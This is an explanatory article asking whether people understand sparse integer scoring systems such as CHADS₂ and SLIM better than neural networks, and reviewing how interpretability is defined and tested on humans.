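# Do people understand sparse linear models with integer coefficients better than deep networks, and how can interpretability be tested on people?

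## The models and what it means to understand them

In machine learning, a model is a procedure that takes a description of a case, such as a patient or a loan applicant, and returns a prediction about it. Interpretability usually means how well people can understand a model. Researchers commonly consider small linear models with whole-number weights interpretable and deep neural networks uninterpretable. The difference matters in medicine, lending and the courts, where somebody may need to check or dispute a prediction. However, the term has no agreed technical meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed how researchers used it and found that they meant several distinct things, so linear models can be more interpretable in one sense but not in another. Testing the claim on people therefore requires defining the two kinds of model and what a person who understands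 one can do.

### Linear models and scoring systems

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a fixed number, the feature's weight, and adds up the results together with a constant:

total = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

For a yes-or-no prediction, the user compares the total with a threshold. With a suitable constant w₀, the threshold is zero, so a positive total means yes and a negative total means no.

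Logistic regression, a linear model widely used in medicine and statistics, turns the total t into a probability p by the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Solving for t gives t = log(p/(1−p)), which is called the log-odds. The weights add up in log-odds, so the same increase in the total can change the probability by different amounts. A total of 0 corresponds to 50%, 1 to 73%, 3 to 95% and 4 to 98%. Raising the total from 0 to 1 therefore adds about 23 percentage points, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only about 3.

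A linear model is sparse if it uses few features, so that most of its weights are zero. Some methods produce much sparser models than others. In *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems*, Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013) fitted several kinds of model to a 1,431-feature dataset on internet advertisements. Logistic regression typically kept 616 coefficients, and their own method kept 14.

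A scoring system is a sparse linear model whose weights are small whole numbers. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, define it as a linear model that requires users only to add, subtract and multiply a few small numbers to make a prediction. One of the 2013 examples classifies breast tumours by adding three cell measurements, subtracting 10, and predicting malignancy if the result is positive. Readings of 5, 4 and 3 give 2, so the tumour is classified as malignant. To find such weights, the method searches a limited set of whole numbers, for instance −10 to 10, and penalises both wrong predictions and non-zero weights. It also selects x₁ + x₂ over 2x₁ + 2x₂, because the two make identical predictions and the first has smaller weights.

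### A worked example: CHADS₂

Doctors used scoring systems long before anyone optimised them by computer. CHADS₂ estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can let blood pool and clot in the heart. Gage, Waterman and colleagues built it by merging two earlier schemes (*Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke*, 2001). It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, age 75 or over and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief stroke-like episode). The letters stand for the items, and the subscript marks the double weight. Ustun and Rudin point out that physicians set these points by hand rather than using an algorithm to fit them to data.

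Gage and colleagues then checked the score against the records of 1,733 American Medicare patients aged 65 to 95 who had left hospital without a prescription for the anticoagulant warfarin. Over 2,121 patient-years, 94 of them returned to hospital with an ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked blood vessel.

| CHADS₂ score | Strokes per 100 patient-years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2.8 |
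| 2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 18.2 |

A patient aged 78 with hypertension and an earlier stroke, but no heart failure or diabetes, scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. For that score, the table gives 8.5 strokes per 100 patient-years, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.3 to 11.1. Each further point multiplies the rate by about 1.5, so the points add on a logarithmic scale of risk, much as the weights of a logistic regression add in log-odds. *A case-based approach to implementing guidelines for stroke prevention* classifies a score of 0 as low risk, 1 as moderate, and 2 or more as high.

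Most guidelines have replaced CHADS₂ with a longer score, CHA₂DS₂-VASc, and European guidelines have since 2024 used a variant that leaves out the patient's sex (Saito, Tateishi and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*). Japan's *JCS/JHRS 2024 Guideline Focused Update on Management of Cardiac Arrhythmias* still recommends CHADS₂ and advises anticoagulant treatment for scores of 1 or higher.

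### Neural networks

A neural network consists of the same kind of weighted sums with a nonlinear step between them. A very small example, invented for illustration and with no medical value, takes three of the patient's features as inputs: H for hypertension, A for age 75 or over, and S for an earlier stroke. Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent.

u = the larger of 0 and (H + A − 1)

v = the larger of 0 and (2S − 1)

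total = 2u + 2v − 1

The quantities u and v are called hidden units because they are neither inputs nor outputs. For the 78-year-old patient both equal 1, the total is 3, and the logistic formula converts it to a probability of 95%. Without hypertension, u would be 0, the total 1 and the probability 73%. For a 70-year-old with the same earlier stroke, u is 0 and the total is 1 with or without hypertension. Hypertension therefore adds 2 to the log-odds at 78 and nothing at 70, so this network has no fixed number of points for it, whereas CHADS₂ adds one point for hypertension at any age.

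A deep network has several layers of hidden units, each layer taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. There is no official minimum number of layers. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had members of the public work through small networks on paper-like forms, with hidden units of the kind described above. The paper's text describes one hidden layer of three units, but its printed example has two such layers. With two inputs, that example takes 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 multiplications, while a logistic regression on the same inputs takes two. In the printed case, the first 15 multiplications give 0 for all three units of the second layer, so the answer depends only on the final constant, −4.78.

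The term "deep network" covers networks small enough to work through by hand on a page and networks too large for a person to compute in a lifetime. Networks that recognise images or write text have millions or billions of weights. An experiment on a small network can show how errors begin, but it is weak evidence about how people cope with large ones, which they encounter in very different ways.

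### Lipton's three senses of transparency

Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces information about a trained model's behaviour. He distinguishes three senses of transparency.

*Simulatability* means that a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. CHADS₂ meets this definition, but the logistic regression with 616 coefficients does not, although both are linear. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, but Lipton expects the ambiguity to span only a few orders of magnitude because human capacity is so limited. He concludes that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a linear model with very many features or an unwieldy list of rules. The work of using a model also doesn't depend only on its size.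 In a decision tree, each answer sends the user down one branch, and Slack and colleagues counted 17 operations for one input and 32 for another in the same tree.

*Decomposability* means that each input, weight and calculation in the model has its own intuitive explanation. CHADS₂ also has this property, since each item is a diagnosis or an age. The logistic regressions in Slack and colleagues' experiment lack it, because the researchers generated artificial data and labelled the inputs a, b, c and so on to keep participants' outside knowledge from interfering. A participant could therefore carry out every step correctly even though none of the steps meant anything.

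A linear model's weights can mislead even when its features are familiar. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. A linear model also often needs heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of a deep network, which can start from raw ones. The network can therefore be more decomposable at the level of the inputs, whether or not its hidden units can be interpreted.

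*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Lipton says that for linear models, mathematicians understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training converges to a unique solution. For deep learning, they cannot guarantee in advance that training will work on a new problem. The term applies awkwardly to CHADS₂, which never had a training algorithm.

Later authors have kept the term "algorithmic transparency" but changed its meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a benchmark from 2026, sorts its models by Lipton's three terms, but counts a model as algorithmically transparent if the mathematics from input to output is open to scrutiny. Read literally, that would include any deep network with published weights. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) is stricter, requiring that mathematical analysis be able to explore the model fully.

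Analysts attribute all of these properties to models without testing people. The 2026 benchmark, for example, limits the depth of its decision trees to ensure that they are simulatable. Finding out whether a given person can simulate a tree of that depth requires giving that person a task.

### Tasks that show understanding

In forward simulation, a person is given an input and predicts the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, add that the correct answer is the model's output, regardless of the truth. If CHADS₂ gives a patient a score of 4, a person who predicts 4 is correct even if the patient never has another stroke.

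A what-if question asks how a change to a known input would affect the output. Slack and colleagues measured this alongside forward simulation, and Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call it counterfactual simulation. Doshi-Velez and Kim use the same term for the reverse task, in which the participant sees the input and the output and must find a change that would produce a different, desired output. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) uses the term their way. Separate, plain names for the two tasks are useful because a what-if question has one right answer, while the reverse task may have several or none.

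Error detection requires more of the person, who has to notice that a prediction is wrong and supply a better one. This takes some knowledge of the world as well as of the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim also list a task in which people pick the better of two explanations, but this measures preference, and a person can prefer an explanation without being able to use it.

The patient with a score of 4 shows how someone can have one of these abilities without another. Suppose a nurse adds up the points correctly, and so passes forward simulation. Asked what the score would be if the patient were 88 instead of 78, the nurse may well say that it would rise, having learned that older patients get more points. It would stay at 4, because the age item adds points only once, at 75. The nurse could get this right by adding again with the list of items at hand, so the result depends on whether the experimenter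 allows that. Slack and colleagues did not allow it. For the what-if question, they showed participants their earlier working but gave them no blank fields in which to redo it.

The reverse also happens. A doctor who remembers that an earlier stroke counts double, and has forgotten half of the other items, can say that without the stroke a score of 4 would be 2, though the doctor could not reliably score a new patient. That answer is incomplete if the question was about risk, since losing two points lowers the rate from 8.5 to 4.0 for this patient, but from 4.0 to 1.9 for someone who started at 2.

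Someone who wants to change a model's output needs to know which inputs can be changed, and the weights don't include that information. Removing the earlier stroke and one other item would leave the patient with a score of 1, outside the high-risk group, but no treatment can undo a past stroke. Credit scores are easier to change. Lipton describes borrowers who request higher credit limits while spending as before, which improves their debt ratio, and therefore their score, without making them any more able to repay.

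An error can also go unnoticed when the arithmetic is correct. The figure of 8.5 comes from patients who left hospital without a prescription for warfarin. If the 78-year-old already takes an anticoagulant, the figure is probably too high, and adding 1 + 1 + 2 correctly would not reveal that.

Understanding CHADS₂ is also different from understanding stroke. If treatment lowers the patient's blood pressure, a cardiologist would expect the risk of stroke to fall, and the Japanese guideline update supports this. In one registry, patients with high blood pressure at the outset had about the same stroke risk as those with low readings (a hazard ratio, the ratio of the two groups' stroke rates, of 1.01). When researchers used the reading closest to the stroke instead, the ratio was 2.80. But CHADS₂ still counts a point for treated hypertension, so "the risk goes down" is the wrong answer to a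 what-if question about the score, even though it is right about the disease.

The stroke rates also don't hold exactly across populations. Among Japanese patients not taking anticoagulants, even those with five or more points on HELT-E₂S₂, a newer Japanese score, had strokes at a rate of 5.82% a year, below the American rate for a CHADS₂ score of 4. Participants with medical training may therefore do worse on questions about the model because of what they know about patients, which is one reason Slack and colleagues chose meaningless inputs.

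### What the person gets to see

The claim that people understand scoring systems more readily than deep networks does not specify what they are shown. Participants may see the model's weights (a clear presentation) or only its inputs and outputs (a black-box presentation), in which case they have to infer the rest.

If participants can see inside both models, the scoring system's shorter arithmetic alone gives it a large advantage, and a comparison with a network of realistic size is hardly worth testing. When both models are black boxes, participants cannot see that the weights are whole numbers or how many are zero, so they can only learn from examples. A network that behaves regularly on the cases they see might then be about as easy to predict as a linear model.

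Post-hoc explanations complicate the comparison further. Some highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. Lipton warns that these apply only locally and can change greatly when a single pixel moves, whereas the weights of a linear model hold for every input. Another method, attributed by Lipton to Ribeiro and colleagues, explains a single prediction of any model by fitting a separate sparse linear model to its behaviour near that input. A participant who receives such an explanation of a deep network is therefore reading a sparse linear model, and it is unclear how far from the original input that model still matches the network.

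An experimenter could compare a scoring system whose weights are visible with a black-box network, since people often encounter the two in those forms. If participants then did better with the scoring system, the experimenter could not tell whether the cause was its few whole-number weights or the fact that participants could see any weights at all.

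## Why scoring systems are called interpretable, and how rarely this is tested

Physicians wrote CHADS₂ by hand, but several algorithms now learn scoring systems from data. The researchers who developed these algorithms have also made the fullest case that people understand scoring systems easily. Part of that case is in the mathematics, which uses the number of features as a proxy for ease of understanding.

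### How SLIM learns a scoring system

SLIM, short for Supersparse Linear Integer Models, is the method that produced the breast-tumour score with three measurements. It starts from N past cases with known outcomes and looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

(wrong predictions ÷ N) + C₀ × (number of non-zero weights) + ε × (sum of the weights' absolute values)

The constant w₀ carries no penalty, and the user chooses in advance which whole numbers the weights may take.

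The first term is the share of past cases that the model gets wrong. Most methods for fitting linear models instead minimise a smoother quantity that is easier for computers to handle, so anyone who wants whole numbers has to round the results. The developers of SAPS II, a score for the risk of death in intensive care, multiplied their logistic regression weights by 10 and rounded them. Ustun and Rudin object that rounding can change both a model's accuracy and its number of features. SLIM avoids rounding by searching only among whole numbers.

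The second term adds a fixed penalty, C₀, for every feature, so SLIM drops a feature if doing so lowers accuracy by less than C₀. Suppose there are 1,000 past cases and C₀ is 0.01. Ignoring the tiny third term, a model with five features and 150 errors has a total penalty of 0.150 + 0.050 = 0.200. Adding a sixth feature that corrects five errors raises the total to 0.145 + 0.060 = 0.205, so SLIM leaves it out. SLIM would include the feature only if it corrected more than ten errors.

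The third term only breaks ties, such as the one between x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ + 2x₂. Its multiplier ε must be small enough that the term never outweighs a single error or feature. With 1,000 cases and ten features whose weights cannot exceed 10, the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 100, so any ε below 0.00001 is small enough.

Finding the best weights is hard because there are so many possible combinations. In a project with the sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital, Ustun and Rudin had 33 yes-or-no features. Each could take one of 21 weights (the whole numbers from −10 to 10), which gives more than 10⁴³ combinations. They used integer programming, a family of search methods that can rule out large groups of combinations without trying each one, and ran the search for an hour.

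The project's aim was to predict obstructive sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, from the records of 1,922 patients. The doctors set three conditions. The score could wrongly flag at most 20% of patients without the condition, it could not contradict what was already known about risk factors, and it could use at most five features, so that other physicians could understand it quickly. SLIM returned this score, which predicts sleep apnoea if the total exceeds 1:

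| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 |
| Female | −6 |

In cross-validation, which tests a method on patients left out of the training data, SLIM detected 61.4% of patients with sleep apnoea and wrongly flagged 20.9% of those without it. Under the same conditions, the lasso, a standard method for fitting sparse linear models with decimal weights, detected 29.3% of patients with sleep apnoea and wrongly flagged 8.6% of those without it.

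### RiskSLIM and FasterRisk

SLIM predicts yes or no, but doctors often want a risk, as in the CHADS₂ table. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) therefore introduced RiskSLIM, which replaces the count of errors with the logistic loss. If a patient has the condition and the model's total is t, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵗ). This is 0.05 for a total of 3, 0.31 for 1, 1.31 for −1 and 3.05 for −3. SLIM's loss for the same four totals is 0, 0, 1 and 1. RiskSLIM thus penalises a confident mistake more than a narrow one, which pushes the totals towards values that work as log-odds. It keeps SLIM's penalty for each feature and the restriction to whole numbers. It does not need a tie-breaking term, because doubling every weight now changes the predicted probabilities.

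Ustun and Rudin judge these scores by their calibration and AUC. In a well-calibrated score, for example, about 10% of the patients assigned a 10% risk turn out to have the condition. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher total than a randomly chosen patient without it. RiskSLIM can also prove that no better score exists on the training data within the user's limits, but the proof takes time. On artificial data with 50,000 cases and 20 features, it had a good score after 9 minutes and the best one after 234 minutes.

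*FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) uses a quicker search that does not prove its result is the best possible. It begins with decimal weights, adding one feature at a time and keeping the ten most promising models at each stage. It then collects other models with different features and a loss that is, by default, at most 30% higher. Finally, it turns each into a scoring system by multiplying the weights by a constant and rounding them one after another, so that each rounding can offset errors from earlier ones.

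Liu and colleagues use the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 to show why multiplying before rounding matters. Simple rounding gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which removes half of the features and makes the largest weight equal to the next two. Multiplying by 3 before rounding gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The total must then be divided by 3 to recover the risk, but whoever prepares the table of risks can do that once, so the user only adds small whole numbers.

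### What the developers measured

These papers list their contributions as algorithms, mathematical guarantees, software, comparisons of accuracy and running time, and two applications at Massachusetts General Hospital. They list no experiment that tests whether people understand the scores.

As evidence that scoring systems are interpretable, the papers mostly cite how widely people use them. Ustun and Rudin write that risk scores are popular because decision-makers often find them easy to use and understand. Liu and colleagues likewise write that people have created them for a century because they are easy to understand. However, a score can also spread because it needs no computer or because a guideline recommends it. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (Ustun, Tracà and Rudin, 2013) distinguishes an interpretable model, which is easy to understand, from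 a practical one, which is easy to use. Wide use is good evidence that scoring systems are practical but much weaker evidence that they are interpretable.

The sleep apnoea project offers a little direct evidence. Ustun and Rudin report that trying the score on typical patients helped their medical collaborators restate it as a rule. For men, the rule predicts sleep apnoea if the patient is 60 or over, has hypertension or has a body mass index of at least 30. For women, it predicts sleep apnoea if the patient has a body mass index of at least 40 and either has hypertension or is 60 or over.

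The rule for men is correct, but the rule for women is incomplete. A woman of 65 with hypertension and a body mass index of 25 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, which is above the threshold, so the score predicts sleep apnoea and the rule does not. The rule is wrong for two of the 24 kinds of patient that the score distinguishes. This may only be a slip in writing up the rule, but the model has only five items, and both the specialists and the researchers who built it published the description without catching the mistake.

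### Four premises

The argument that scoring systems are easy to understand has four premises: the model has few enough terms to hold in working memory, whole numbers make the arithmetic easy, a feature's points don't depend on the other features, and the features mean something to the user.

Both SLIM papers support the premise about memory by citing the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. The sleep apnoea score is within that range, but SLIM does not always produce a model that small. On the internet advertisements data, it kept 14 coefficients, above Miller's upper limit of nine.

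It is also unclear which part of the task strains memory. Someone with the score printed on a card needs to remember only the running total while adding, which takes longer with fifteen items than with five but is no harder. Working memory matters more for understanding the whole model at once, for example when working out which combinations of items exceed the threshold. The sleep apnoea rule was an attempt to state these combinations, and it was wrong even though the model had only five items.

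Learning a score by heart uses another kind of memory. Liu and colleagues say that the names of risk scores usually reveal the full model, as in CHADS₂. The name helps a doctor recall the items, but not their exact definitions. Liu and colleagues list the first item as past chronic heart failure, but Gage and colleagues gave the point for recent congestive heart failure. A patient whose heart failure was many years ago could therefore get a different score from each description.

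The premise about arithmetic is more plausible, although whole numbers alone do not explain it. Short decimals can be scaled up to whole numbers without changing a model's predictions. For sleep apnoea, the lasso produced a model with weights of 0.13 for snoring, 0.12 for hypertension and −0.26 for being female, and a constant of −0.17. Multiplying these by 100 gives 13, 12, −26 and −17. The points in a scoring system are easier to add because they are small and because yes-or-no items require no multiplication. Experiments on hand calculation can measure how much this reduces mistakes.

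Ustun and colleagues also favor whole numbers because they help users compare the influence of different features. They support this with research showing that people are poor at estimating the association between three or more variables. That is a good reason to write the weights down, but it applies equally to decimals.

The third premise is true of the total score. In the sleep apnoea score, a body mass index of 30 or over adds two points for every patient, but the effect of those points on the prediction depends on the rest of the score. They change the prediction from no to yes for a man of 50 without hypertension, whose total rises from 0 to 2, but don't change it for a woman of the same age without hypertension, whose total rises from −6 to −4. If the score is converted to a probability on the logistic scale, the same number of points also changes the risk by different amounts, depending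 on the starting total.

The user also can't always change one item at a time. One of the scores that Liu and colleagues learned from mammography data gives a breast lesion −2 points for an oval shape and 4 for an irregular one. If a radiologist reclassifies an oval lesion as irregular, the total rises by 6, because the 4 points are added and the −2 is removed. A user who looks only at the line for irregular shapes would expect a rise of 4.

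Whether the features mean anything depends on who is using the score. A radiologist knows that a spiculated margin is a lesion edge with thin lines radiating from it, but most patients do not. SLIM's formula counts the features regardless of what they describe, so the person who prepares the data has to choose ones that the intended users will recognise.

Even when the features are familiar, the points may not reflect anything definite about the disease. Liu and colleagues print a second score from the same mammography data, with almost the same accuracy (a test AUC of 0.859, against 0.853 for the first). It omits the item for oval shapes and adds a point for patients aged 45 or over. For a 50-year-old patient with an oval lesion whose margin is neither circumscribed (sharply outlined) nor spiculated, the first score gives a 22.8% risk of malignancy and the second gives 34.6%. A user could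 fully understand both scores and still not know which estimate to believe.

Ustun and colleagues also want the points to agree with what experts already believe, and SLIM lets the user decide in advance whether a feature may add or subtract points. This makes a score easier to accept, but it can hide a fault in the data. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively, so using the model to decide who needed treatment would have been dangerous. A doctor who saw a negative weight for asthma might well have spotted the problem. But if the developers had ruled out negative weights for asthma, the model would probably have dropped the feature, and the doctor would have seen nothing odd.

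The same constraint complicates any test of understanding. If every item raises or lowers the score as an expert expects, the expert can often predict the output from medical knowledge without understanding the score.

### Lipton's objection and the reply to it

Lipton objects to the general claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, because linear models lose simulatability when they have very many features and decomposability when the features are heavily engineered. He considers the claim uncontroversial only for algorithmic transparency. To illustrate the problem with engineered features, he cites his work with colleagues on hospital records that follow patients over time. Linear models came close to the accuracy of recurrent neural networks only when they used features that were hard to interpret.

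A defender of scoring systems can reply that they keep both properties because they are a special kind of linear model, with few features and usually plain ones. This reply is sound, and on some data scoring systems lose little accuracy. In the sleep apnoea project, SLIM detected 61.4% of cases using five features. Ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks weights without setting them to zero, detected 66.0% using 30 features, with almost the same rate of false alarms. But the reply depends on having plain features that predict the outcome. Patient records often contain them, whereas a photograph consists of pixels, which somebody would first have to turn into a short list of meaningful items.

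Scoring systems also lack some of the algorithmic transparency that Lipton attributes to linear models, because training them may not produce a unique solution. When the weights must be whole numbers, several different models may be equally good, and FasterRisk is designed to return a collection of nearly equivalent ones. RiskSLIM can prove that its score is optimal on the training data, but other scores may be just as good.

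Lipton asks researchers to state which sense of interpretability they mean. He thinks they can then demonstrate transparency directly from the model, and he asks for evidence of success mainly where they offer post-hoc explanations. This seems too lenient for simulatability, which is defined in terms of what a person can do in reasonable time, because the number of steps is only a rough guide to that.

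### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three ways of evaluating interpretability. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users carry out the real task. For CHADS₂, an experimenter could compare the treatment decisions of doctors who have the score with those of doctors who have a different model. Human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simpler task, which might be asking members of the public to score invented patients. Functionally grounded evaluation replaces participants with a proxy measure, such as the number of non-zero weights.

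Testing a model on doctors is expensive, and their decisions also depend on things other than the model. Members of the public are easier to recruit, but their results may not apply in a clinic. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most suitable once experiments with people have validated the class of model. Proxies may also be the only option if a method is immature or an experiment would be unethical.

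Doshi-Velez and Kim complain that researchers often start with a proxy for interpretability. The researchers declare a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models, and then present an algorithm that finds the best model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that such claims are somewhat plausible, since researchers are people too and the models look understandable to them. But this approach gives no way to tell whether all models in the class are equally interpretable, or how to compare a model that uses few features with one that is simple in some other way.

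The complaint fits SLIM closely. Ustun and colleagues start with a general formula that adds an "interpretability score" to accuracy, then define that score using the number of non-zero weights and the tie-breaking term. Yet they warn in the same paper that complexity measures are not interpretability measures and that sparsity is only one aspect of interpretability.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the 2026 benchmark, compares nine methods for predicting quantities and seven for predicting categories on 216 datasets. It still classifies methods using Lipton's terms. Decision trees and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, count as simulatable. All linear models count as decomposable, regardless of how many features they use.

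By this scheme, CHADS₂ would be decomposable, and a formula containing a logarithm or a sine would be simulatable. The benchmark's search allowed both functions, in formulas of up to 70 elements, although the formulas it selected were much smaller. The "decomposable" group also includes polynomial regression, which multiplies features together. With ten features, and products of up to three at a time, there are 285 possible terms before the method removes any. The benchmark's developers acknowledge that they did not try to quantify interpretability, because no agreed measure exists, and used structural proxies such as the size of a tree. This is reasonable in a comparison of accuracy and training time, which was their purpose, but the labels are not findings about people.

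### How many papers test the claim on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to count how often explainable AI (XAI) researchers test their methods on people. With a professional librarian's help, they searched Scopus, a large database of research papers and preprints.

| Stage | Papers | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
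| Terms for explainable or interpretable AI | 18,254 | 100% |
| Terms suggesting human evaluation as well | 253 | 1.39% |
| On topic after reading | 237 | 1.30% |
| Some form of human study | 128 | 0.70% |

Three people with a background in the field scored each of the 253 papers. They excluded 16 as off topic and found no human evaluation in 109. Some of these claimed their method was explainable by design and so needed no experiment, which is also the usual position on scoring systems.

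The 0.7% figure is best read as a lower bound. To reach the second stage, a paper's title or abstract had to contain a word such as "human" or "user" followed closely by one such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The filter's word list includes neither "study" nor "participants", so an abstract reporting "a user study with 200 participants" would not match. Suh and colleagues did not read the 18,001 papers that failed the filter, but counted them all as having no human study. Reading a random sample of them would show roughly how many studies the filter missed.

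Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%, but some earlier surveys they cite found much higher rates. In one review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five evaluated a method with users. In another, 8 of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included user testing. A third review, of 23 workshop papers, found no testing with people. These samples are small or come from particular venues, so they do not settle the true rate either. They suggest that human studies are a minority, though perhaps not as rare as one in 140.

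The denominator of 18,254 papers includes some that use explanations to make scientific discoveries, which specialists can check directly. Suh and colleagues accept that these papers may need no user study and believe they are few, but have not counted them. The search left out reviews, workshop papers and work in languages other than English.

The survey's count may leave out most research on scoring systems. Its first filter looked for the term "XAI", or for words such as "interpretable" or "transparent" right beside "AI" or "machine learning". The titles and abstracts of the RiskSLIM and FasterRisk papers contain neither the term nor any such pairing. The survey therefore describes practice in a neighbouring field, and the rate for scoring systems remains unknown.

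The 128 human studies also vary in quality. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many recruited students to judge tools meant for doctors or pilots. According to Suh and colleagues, many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, and a person could say yes without being able to work out a single prediction.

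## Working out a prediction by hand

A scoring system should have its clearest advantage over a neural network when people work out predictions by hand, because it involves much less arithmetic. Researchers have tested this on members of the public with small models, and hospital audits have measured how often nurses get a score wrong in routine work. In both settings, people make more mistakes than one would expect from such short arithmetic.

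### Counting the steps

A scoring system with five items, written as a weighted sum, takes 10 steps to work out. A neural network with three hidden units and the same five inputs takes 40. Each hidden unit needs 5 multiplications, 5 additions (including one for its constant) and a comparison with zero. The output needs 3 multiplications, 3 additions and 1 comparison.

| | Multiplications | Additions | Comparisons | Total |
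|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-item score | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Network with three hidden units | 18 | 18 | 4 | 40 |

Suppose a person has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of getting every step right is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, for the score and 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, for the network. A network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units, which is tiny by current standards, takes 20,301 steps. At five seconds a step, that is 28 hours of work, and even a person who averaged one mistake in 10,000 steps would have a 13% chance of finishing without any.

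These figures are illustrative, because the 1% is an assumption and real slips are not independent. A person who misreads the instructions will repeat the same mistake on every line. A slip also doesn't always change the final class. In the sleep apnoea score, a man of 65 with hypertension and a body mass index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. The threshold is 1, so a doctor who gets 9 or 8 by mistake still makes the same prediction. Slips can disappear inside a network too, because a hidden unit outputs 0 for any negative sum.

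### Trees, logistic regressions and networks on worksheets

Slack and colleagues gave 1,000 people a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. For each model, participants worked out the prediction for one input and then answered a what-if question in which one value had changed. Slack and colleagues compare this to the work of a defence lawyer, who may want to check that a client's risk score is correct and argue about how much a small change would affect it.

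The four artificial datasets had two, three or five inputs and were simple enough for every model to reach 100% accuracy on test cases. The researchers had planned a dataset with ten inputs but dropped it because people took too long in pilot studies. They chose the cases so that half of the correct answers were "yes" and half of the what-if changes altered the prediction. A participant who guessed or always repeated the earlier answer would be right half the time.

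Participants followed the decision tree on a diagram. For the logistic regression, they filled in a worksheet with one line per input, multiplying across and then adding down. They added the constant, entered the total in the formula 1/(1 + 2.7^(−total)), and answered "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. The instructions suggested typing this formula into Google's search bar. The worksheet for the network had the same layout, with a block of lines for each unit and a page for each layer.

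Slack and colleagues analysed the answers of the 930 people who solved a simple addition problem and said they had tried their best throughout.

| Correct answers, out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| What-if question | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

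Because guessing alone gives 50%, the percentages overstate how many participants could work out the answer. If a share k of them could and everyone else guessed, the share of correct answers would be k + (1 − k)/2. For forward simulation, solving for k gives 54% for the tree, 27% for the logistic regression and 20% for the network. These estimates are rough, since someone who miscalculates is not guessing, but they suggest that only about one person in four could simulate a linear model with at most five inputs, even with a worksheet and a calculator.

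In forward simulation, the logistic regression leads the network by 36 people, or about four percentage points, but the lead is not statistically clear. The p-value is the probability of a lead at least this large if the two models were equally easy. Slack and colleagues multiplied every p-value by 28 because they had considered 28 statistical tests, some of which could look significant by luck. The corrected value here is 1.3, which is no evidence of a difference. The uncorrected value is about 0.046, just under the usual limit of 0.05 for a single test, so the lead may still be real.

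The researchers used a test meant for two separate groups of people, although the same 930 people had used both models. Comparing each person's two answers might settle the matter, because it would account for some people being better at arithmetic than others.

The difference between the models is clearer on the what-if question. On that question, the logistic regression had 80 more correct answers than the network (corrected p = 0.003), and the difference is clearer still for getting both parts right. Slack and colleagues conclude that people could not answer what-if questions about the network, because their 54% accuracy was not clearly above chance (the corrected interval runs from 49% to 59%). But this doesn't show that people were guessing, and without the correction the p-value for doing better than chance would be about 0.03.

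The linear model does better here because the effect of a change is easier to follow. If an input with a weight of −0.21 rises by 10, the total falls by 2.1, and the participant only has to check whether that takes it below zero. In the network example that Slack and colleagues print, input a falls from −85 to −89. This raises the first hidden unit above its earlier value of 206.54, which pushes two units in the next layer further below zero, so they still output 0 and the answer remains "no". A participant could read this off the completed worksheet without recalculating anything, but only by understanding how the zeros stop the change from affecting the answer.

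### The operation count

Slack and colleagues also wanted a measure that would predict how well people do with a model. They ran each model as a computer program and counted its arithmetic and true-or-false operations. In a decision tree, each branching point adds three operations: one to look up a value, one to check whether the path has ended, and one to choose a branch. The end of the path adds two more. The tree mentioned earlier therefore took 17 operations for an input with five branching points on its path and 32 for an input with ten.

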